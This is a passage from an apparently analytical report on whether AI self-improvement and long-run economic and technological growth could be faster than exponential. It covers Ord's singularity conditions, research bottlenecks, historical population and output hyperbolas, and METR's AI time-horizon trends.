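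Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Tadepalli's figure comes from efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.92) and research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.86). At these rates, each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

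Small changes in what counts as an input or output would move that result across the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Dividing these by Tadepalli's growth in staff would give ratios of about 0.5 and 2.7. Researchers also use computing power, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort had grown that fast, Tadepalli's ratio would be 0.77.

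In Tadepalli's own model, a ratio above 1 isn't enough for growth to explode, because the model also tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI becomes more efficient only at tasks it can already do, the tasks left to people eventually limit growth. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Growth explodes only if both kinds of progress are fast enough, though AI never has to take over every task. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli doesn't present this as a probability because the data are too noisy and describe the past. Efficiency is usually the tighter constraint, and uncertainty about how fast it improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

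Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop can sustain itself while people still do much of the work only if a one-point rise in AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of this gain since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, and there are signs that it has been rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, which must exceed 1 for improvements to build on themselves. If companies share improvements, the number can exceed 1 for the industry even when it is below 1 for every company.

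Better AI creates another feedback loop by earning revenue that buys more chips and research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this loop and the benefits that research in one sector brings to others. Growth in their model is explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation matched to AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

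Dates like this depend on the size of λ as well as the ratio λ/β. If the ratio is 1.2, the returns exponent is 1.17 when λ is 1 but only 1.08 when λ is 0.5. From the same starting growth rate, the singularity is twice as far away when λ is 0.5.

### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a product of the formula. If the speed of progress is some general function f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these times:

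t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive as A increases. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. Super-exponential growth has a weaker requirement, that f(A)/A rises without limit.

Technology could grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite at a finite date. The simplest example is dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is the double exponential A₀^(e^t). Starting from 2, capability reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

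In smooth growth equations, only a narrow range of growth is faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Technology A has no singularity if its growth rate is proportional to A log A, but it does if the rate is proportional to A(log A)². A little duplicated research, or a slight tendency for new ideas to get harder to find ("fishing out"), could slow growth to exponential or below. The range is much wider if technology improves in steps.

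### Why the time per loop matters

AI systems improve their successors in steps, because people or AI systems must design, train and deploy each successor before the next round can begin. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them. The steps in AI development can last months or years.

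If each loop takes a fixed time, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are. Suppose one loop takes a year and squares capability. Starting from 2, capability goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over four years. The average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to 6, then 3, then 1.5, which could easily be mistaken for the approach to a singularity soon after the fourth year. But each year contains only a finite number of doublings, even though that number is twice the previous year's, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. A singularity is also impossible if the loops get shorter but never fall below some fixed minimum length.

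A singularity requires infinitely many loops before some date. In Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the first loop takes a year and the nth takes 1/n years. The total time grows without limit, though slowly (a million loops take 14 years), so there is no singularity even if every loop multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. If the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many loops fit into about 101 years, and a singularity follows even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to capability. Ord concludes that singular growth depends mainly on making the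 loops shorter, and that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default outcome once loops take time.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling the researchers themselves run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on:

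2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

This is the discrete counterpart of r = 2. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half. The twentieth would take two minutes, and the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't grow exponentially from one generation to the next. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, successive generations take 2 years, 2/4 of a year, 2/9 of a year and so on, which add up to 3.3 years. The total is infinite if the nth generation is only n times as fast.

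A minimum generation time removes the singularity from all these examples. If nobody can produce a new generation of chips in less than three months, Solomonoff's doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and then three months each. After four years, when computing speed becomes infinite in the idealised version, it has risen 32-fold and continues to grow exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely for AI. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that manages its own prompts and tools, but they affect a small part of the process and would soon run out of improvements.

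### Bottlenecks in research

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If thinking and experiments are perfect complements, so that more of one is useless without more of the other, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and the returns exponent falls back to 1 − β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from data on AI companies. Labour and computing power were strong substitutes in their first model but almost perfect complements in their second, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

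Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If each chip can run twice as many useful experiments whenever efficiency doubles, the supply of experiments grows with A, and the exponent returns to 1 + λ − β. That reply fails if researchers learn only from experiments close to the size of the largest current models, because those experiments then grow in size as fast as efficiency improves. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results don't settle this question, and Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiments out of the model.

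Even with enough chips, there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it within ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. Jones's equation has no such limit. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers always make progress ten times as fast.

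Trammell addresses this problem by adding the technology for dividing and coordinating research as a separate input. If that technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results still hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may still occur but take longer, or AI may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI systems have advantages in coordination because they can share code and start work with identical knowledge. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number that can work together, but not an unlimited number.

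### Are the growth assumptions justified?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for explosive growth has not been made, because ideas become harder to find in almost every field. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers.

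Jones's equation already includes that effect as β, so the dispute is over its size. The semiconductor example is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Computing power therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment, far above the threshold of one. Productivity in Thorstad's sense fell because it took 18 times the effort to keep the same percentage growth rate. But if computing power had itself supplied the extra effort, it would have grown by much more than the 18-fold increase required.

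Thorstad's stronger argument is that fast early growth does not show that growth will last. The hypothesis Thorstad disputes is that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would take many rounds of improvement, over which even mild diminishing returns add up. Thorstad also observes that large increases in computing power have brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings, though the importance of this depends on the scale used to measure performance.

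Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad's view that an explosion requires sustained returns. Whether the integral in the blow-up condition is finite depends on f(A) at every level of capability, including levels that no system has reached. Measured returns above 1 are therefore some evidence for an explosion, but measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or exclude one. A weaker claim is enough for concern about risk, however, because super-exponential growth that lasted only a few more doublings could still produce dangerous technology. Thorstad's doubts about a very long run of growth apply less strongly to this claim.

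Bottlenecks also allow large changes. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. AI may speed up the parts of research where results are easy to check, until the other parts account for most of the time and costs.

### Ceilings and phases

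Physical limits must eventually stop any of these curves. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms across, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Some software is also near its limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that a low-level program using a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency can double that efficiency only once. Ord adds limits on training data and on what intelligence can achieve without experiments. Growth could stop at any of these limits, perhaps well below the most capable system that physics allows. But if the ceiling is many doublings above today's technology, growth would have plenty of room to accelerate before reaching it.

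Putting the minimum generation time and the ceiling together, Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each loop, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential.
3. The loops reach their minimum length. If each still improves capability by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
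4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

On this account super-exponential growth is a transition between two exponentials.

Ord also warns that the shape of the curve may matter less than the speed. If AI made progress ten times as fast on a curve of the same shape, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances, but safety research, company decisions and society's ability to respond might not speed up to match. In the corrected version of Shovelain and Turchin's model, the cumulative probability of catastrophe takes about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% when the number of capable actors doubles every two years. If that number grew ten times as fast, the rise would take less than eleven months, even though growth would still be exponential.

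### Conditions that evidence could check

- **Returns to research.** Software efficiency has to grow faster than research effort, including staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies spend on running AI for their own research.
- **Strength of the loop.** Each gain in AI capability has to raise research productivity by enough, about 15% per index point on Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, and must keep doing so as the easy improvements run out.
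- **Experiments.** AI labour has to be able to replace experimental computing power, or make it go further. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure this.
- **Working in parallel.** Larger teams of AI agents have to keep making faster progress. Trammell suggests giving teams of increasing size the same research problem for a fixed period.
- **Generation time.** The time from one AI model to its successor has to keep falling. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it, for both initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

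## Has technology or the economy grown this way before?

World population provides the clearest test, because a well-known paper fitted it to a hyperbola with a definite date and that date has now passed. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They gathered 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found a curve that typically came within about 7% of them:

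N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time remaining halves. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that under this formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

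The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way, Gibbs reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). The table compares the formula with estimates of the real population from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). It also includes a plain exponential that starts from the real population in 1960 and grows at 1.9% a year, the average rate of the 1950s. Figures are in billions, for 1 July.

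| Year | Von Foerster's formula | Exponential at 1.9% a year | Real population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 10.5 | 8.3 |

For three decades the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same at the halfway point in 1994. On current UN estimates, the population fell behind at about that time. Even if the singularity moves to the end of the forecast's margin of error, in mid-2032, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 31 billion people for 2026, which is far too high.

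The formula's long run of success is weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it seems, because the plain exponential was closer in every year in the table. The two curves barely differ for the first thirty years, so good predictions over that period could not show which was right. The hyperbola fits the more distant past better, since the exponential, extended backwards, implies a world population of one in about the year 800.

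The formula's failure appeared in growth rates much earlier than in population totals. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula implied only 1.7% for that year, but its growth rate kept rising and passed the real one in the mid-1970s. By 1993 it implied 3%, about twice the real rate. The population was still above the formula's total in the 1980s only because it had already been ahead. Doubling times also stopped getting shorter. The population took 47 years to double to four billion and 48 years to double again.

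### More people, more ideas

In most models of animal populations, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people differ because they communicate and so can act as a coalition against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, A, which gives the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r close to 2.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a more specific mechanism. As Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, explains, it combines two ideas. More people produce more inventions, which everybody can use at once, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population. But in a world close to subsistence, people have more surviving children whenever technology raises their income, until the gain per head is gone. Population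 therefore grows in step with technology, which gives:

growth rate of population = c × population

where c is a constant. Ten times as many people means ten times the growth rate, and the result is a hyperbola. Carter (2022), in *Doomsday Revisited*, describes the same pattern in another way. Each doubling of the population since our species emerged has involved roughly the same number of people, on the order of ten billion. That is what one would expect if everyone who ever lived had contributed about equally to the growth of technology.

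Kremer tested the idea on societies that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. The Old World began with the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 their technology and population density followed the same order, and nobody was left on Flinders Island. This is better evidence than the curve alone, because it tests the mechanism across places as well as over time. But there are only five cases, and they differ in climate, crops and animals. The mechanism also poorly explains why many inventions came from small areas in particular periods, such as ancient Greece or Renaissance Italy, while much larger populations elsewhere invented little.

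The second half of the mechanism failed because richer people began to have fewer children, so better technology raised incomes instead of population. Average births per woman fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. *Terra Incognita*, an August 2026 study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, concludes that the world has probably fallen below replacement fertility for the first time, as *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports. Population still grows by about 0.8% a year because past growth left many people of childbearing age. UN projections in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) show it shrinking by 2084.

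Von Foerster would probably not have been surprised. Rocha, who discussed the "doomsday" paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was a tongue-in-cheek way of showing how hopeless it is to assume that a complex system will keep following its past pattern. The "doomsday" paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to a little over two children. The world has reached that level, mostly through people's own choices.

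### World output

Population is an imperfect measure of a society's capacity to innovate, so Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Roodman fitted it with a hyperbola that includes random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can shift the whole later path. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths the fitted model generates.

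Starting from 2019, the model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model's estimated chance that output never becomes infinite is one in 10^69, but this assumes the model has the right form, and Roodman does not take the figure literally. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a later version of the work, keeps the median of 2047 and contrasts it with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

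Randomness greatly affects when this model reaches a singularity. When Roodman runs the model from 10,000 BC, the median date is 1527, but some simulated histories reach the singularity before 3000 BC and others have not reached it by AD 5000. The narrow range around 2047 comes mainly from starting at today's level of output, where the fitted curve is already steep.

Roodman's simpler version, without the random shocks, is easier to check against recent years. It projects world output of $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. A hyperbola through those two points implies growth of about 8.5% a year in 2026, but the world economy is growing at about 3%. The version with shocks allows for slow periods, but Roodman found that all four observations since 1990 were low compared with the model's predictions from earlier history.

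World output appears to have grown faster than exponentially until the mid-twentieth century. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes output from the year 1 to 1973 with equations in which population and the surplus per person both accelerate. Andrey Korotayev and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the same period and found that output would have become infinite in mid-2005. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the break from hyperbolic growth to around 1950 for output and 1963 for population. World output has since grown roughly exponentially, and *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* projects that its growth rate will tend towards 2.5% a year.

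Roodman gives a theoretical reason to take the acceleration seriously anyway. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and reinvests enough of it to double each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. Reinvesting the same share of this larger output adds four units to each input, taking each from two to six, and output rises another ninefold. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever the size of the economy. That assumption fits the past century better than the previous ten thousand years.

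World output grew at an accelerating rate over ten thousand years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains the difference through population. Extra output once led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. Once fertility fell, the number of researchers no longer depended on output in the same way. If new ideas take ever more effort, growth then stays exponential only while the population grows exponentially. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that the lack of acceleration since 1880 is therefore unsurprising, and that super-exponential growth could return if output again led to more people.

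### One curve or several?

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of separate exponentials. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits world output with three phases. In Hanson's round figures, output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* explains that the two readings are hard to tell apart because, on a logarithmic plot, a switch from one exponential to a faster one appears as two straight lines joined by an upward bend. Anyone whose data cover only the bend will see super-exponential growth.

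Roodman's results give Hanson some support. Roodman predicted each observation by fitting the model only to earlier data. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. If the model were right, three given observations would all be that high about one time in a thousand. The industrial revolution therefore looks like a break rather than a continuation of one smooth curve.

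The readings lead to different forecasts. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, but Hanson's phases give no date for the next transition, because two past transitions are very little evidence about when a third will come. Hanson tentatively suggested that a new phase might begin within a century, and that output could double in days if the new phase sped up growth as much as the earlier ones had. That change would also be drastic, but it would involve no singularity, and growth would not accelerate gradually beforehand in a way that a fitted curve could detect.

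Both readings depend on figures for the distant past that may be unreliable. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that estimates of ancient populations are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. Without them, the record mainly shows that growth became much faster around the industrial revolution, and a single change of phase would explain that as well as a smooth acceleration would.

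The way the ancient data were constructed supports Garfinkel's criticism. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is an assumed four million people multiplied by $400 each, a conventional estimate of subsistence income. Many estimates of prehistoric populations multiply the inhabited area of the Earth by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers, so they rise smoothly as people settle new continents, regardless of what happened to technology. In a passage that Roodman quotes from the standard reference work, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones write, "We haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different sources often agree, but the economist Brad DeLong warns in a survey of long-run estimates, hosted by Equitable Growth, that agreement does not make them correct.

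Even taken at face value, the figures are less smooth than the fitted curves. In the population series that Kremer used, as DeLong summarises it, the population grows from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, or about 0.12% a year. Over the next thousand years it reaches only 265 million, or about 0.04% a year. Kremer's equation implies that growth speeds up as the population gets larger, but here it slowed by two thirds after the population had more than tripled. This thousand-year slowdown looks small on a graph covering ten thousand years.

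Garfinkel's criticism mostly does not apply to the last few centuries. Population and output certainly grew faster in 1950 than in 1750, and faster in 1750 than in 1500. But the ancient data are too weak to support the claim that one law produced all of this growth and will therefore continue to hold.

### Computing and DNA sequencing

Records for individual technologies are shorter but much more reliable. *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. For all six, it could reject a constant doubling time but could not reject one that kept shrinking. This is good evidence that information technology accelerated over more than a century. But the series run from telegraphs and mechanical calculators to modern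 electronics, so some of the acceleration may come from switching to faster-improving technologies, as in Hanson's account of the economy.

Kurzweil had already proposed a "law of accelerating returns" for computing. In an essay of that name (2001), Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy since about 1900, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from three years in the first half of the century to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and then to one. Kurzweil explained this with two assumptions. Progress is proportional to the knowledge already gained, which alone would give exponential growth, and the resources that society devotes to computing also grow exponentially:

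dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W

Here W is knowledge, or computing power, and c and k are constants. The solution is a double exponential. The acceleration comes entirely from the growing resources, so if spending levels off, computing power returns to plain exponential growth, even though each generation still helps to design the next. Similarly, Foresight Institute says that faster-than-exponential rises in markets usually come from an influx of new investors and tend to end in a crash. It expected investors to produce a similar rise in AI.

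Kurzweil's curve has not held up so far. It implied that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. A consumer graphics processor at roughly that price could do about 5 × 10^13 standard 32-bit operations per second, around 400 times fewer. The shortfall is about fiftyfold if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI systems mostly use. Doubling times also lengthened instead of shrinking. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, more slowly than in the most recent period Kurzweil covered.

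The cost of DNA sequencing had an even sharper spell of acceleration. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what it costs to sequence a human genome at the centres it funds:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | about 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | about 5 months |
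| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | about 33 months |

The middle period began when the centres moved to a new generation of machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. By 2011, the halving time had shrunk by three quarters. If costs had kept halving every five months after that, with no further acceleration, a genome would have cost about a hundredth of a cent by 2022. The decline in costs slowed once laboratories had adopted the new method, and later improvements were more gradual.

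This matters for models of technological risk that take their growth rates from such figures. Shovelain and Turchin cited the one-year doubling time for DNA sequencing in the 2000s as a sign that progress was speeding up. Sequencing costs did fall about 900-fold in four years, but that pace was a poor guide to the following decade. Even a temporary acceleration, though, can change who can afford a technology.

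### Lists of milestones

Some writers look for acceleration in history as a whole by listing major events from the origin of life to the present and measuring the gaps between them. Kurzweil plotted events from 15 such lists, including ones based on *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the work of the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found that the gaps shrank steadily up to the present. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov used about twenty turning points in the history of life and civilisation. Each phase in his sequence is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, so infinitely many phases would fit into a finite time, which Panov calculated would end around 2004.

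Korotayev reanalysed both kinds of list in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). Simple hyperbolas fitted them almost perfectly. The singularity fell in 2029 for a list compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil had used, and in 2027 for Panov's list. Korotayev interprets these dates as a turning point after which the pace of change should start to slow, and does not expect change to become infinitely fast.

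Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers object that the choice of events creates the acceleration. People know more about recent history and divide it more finely. A list might have one entry for the evolution of multicellular life, which took many millions of years, and separate entries for the telephone, the computer and the internet. Suppose someone compiling a list includes the same number of events for each tenfold step back in time, with three from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000, and so on. The gap between neighbouring events is then proportional to their age, so the frequency of events follows a hyperbola exactly. Its singularity falls on the date the list was compiled, so a list compiled this way in 1500 would have shown a singularity in 1500.

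Kurzweil replies that many independent lists show the same trend. Comparing independent lists reduces the influence of any one author's tastes, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the authors share, and they were all looking back from about the same date. The almost perfect fits don't make the lists more credible either, because real history contains setbacks, such as the thousand years of slow population growth after the year 1. The lists from the late twentieth century also have singularities close to the time they were compiled, as the critics would expect. The lists therefore add very little to the evidence from population, output and technology, which is based at least partly on counts or measurements.

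### What broke the hyperbolas

Faster-than-exponential growth has happened before, sometimes for long periods. World population grew this way for centuries, information technology for more than a hundred years, and DNA sequencing for only a few years. But each hyperbola in this record has a central estimate of when it reaches infinity, and every one whose date has passed stopped fitting the data before then. These include von Foerster's curve for population (2026), Korotayev's for output (2005) and Panov's for milestones (2004). Roodman's median date is still two decades away, but output is already well below the simple version of the curve.

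Population growth stopped accelerating when people chose to have fewer children, which also broke the link from output to more researchers. None of these curves ended because of a physical limit. The historical record is therefore less reassuring about AI than the failed dates alone would suggest, since companies can turn revenue into chips, and chips into more AI workers, without population growth. Roodman names AI as the most plausible route to another economic explosion for this kind of reason, and Davidson's explanation of the past implies that acceleration could resume if AI restored the link from output to research. History shows that a feedback loop of this kind can drive acceleration for a long time, but it can't show whether AI has restored it.

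## Is AI capability growing faster than exponentially now?

On the most widely used measures, AI capability is growing faster than it was a few years ago, but not necessarily faster than exponentially. A switch from one exponential to a steeper one fits the public data at least as well as a growth rate that keeps rising. The strongest evidence of a further speed-up in the past year comes from a single company, which has kept most of it secret.

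### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take over tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. The AI system then makes six attempts at each one. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

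log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α rises with the system's ability, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the system works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without any background on it, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

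### A bend or a break?

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
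| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The enlarged set has no results for the oldest models, so METR used their original scores in the first row. The often-quoted doubling time of about four months is the middle figure in the last column. Part of the change between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. The enlarged set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

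Either super-exponential growth or a single switch to a faster exponential could produce the shrinking figures within each column. If progress had switched to a faster exponential in 2024, a fit starting in 2019 would mix the two rates, and fits with later starting dates would show shorter doubling times because they include less of the slow period. The two explanations can be distinguished by checking whether doubling times kept shrinking after 2024. The next table makes a rough check using METR's estimates on the enlarged set for a few leading models. The estimate for the last model comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

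| From | To | Change in horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 27 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 2.6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5.3 to about 12 hours | 2 months |

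The pace jumped in 2024, but there is no clear sign that doubling times kept shrinking afterwards. The two-month doubling time in the last row is too uncertain to be one, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 would be no better than its predecessor.

The fastest well-measured growth in AI time horizons, from 5 minutes to 60, is also where the scale is least reliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the apparent surge in 2024 may have occurred because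 AI systems passed quickly through this easy range. But the horizon kept doubling in less than four months after leaving that range, compared with about seven months over the long run, so the easy range can't explain the whole speed-up.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and included failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to better engineers. Their times would then understate how hard those tasks are, and the doubling time could change.

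METR tested the shape of the curve directly, but only on models released up to March 2025, where an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Growth could plausibly have sped up at about that time, because companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems whose answers a program can check. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing budgets and can't expand much faster than the rest.

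The original method can't show whether that has happened, because it has too few tasks that are hard enough for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By early 2026 the best models could do almost all the tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, Cotra expected it to exceed 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

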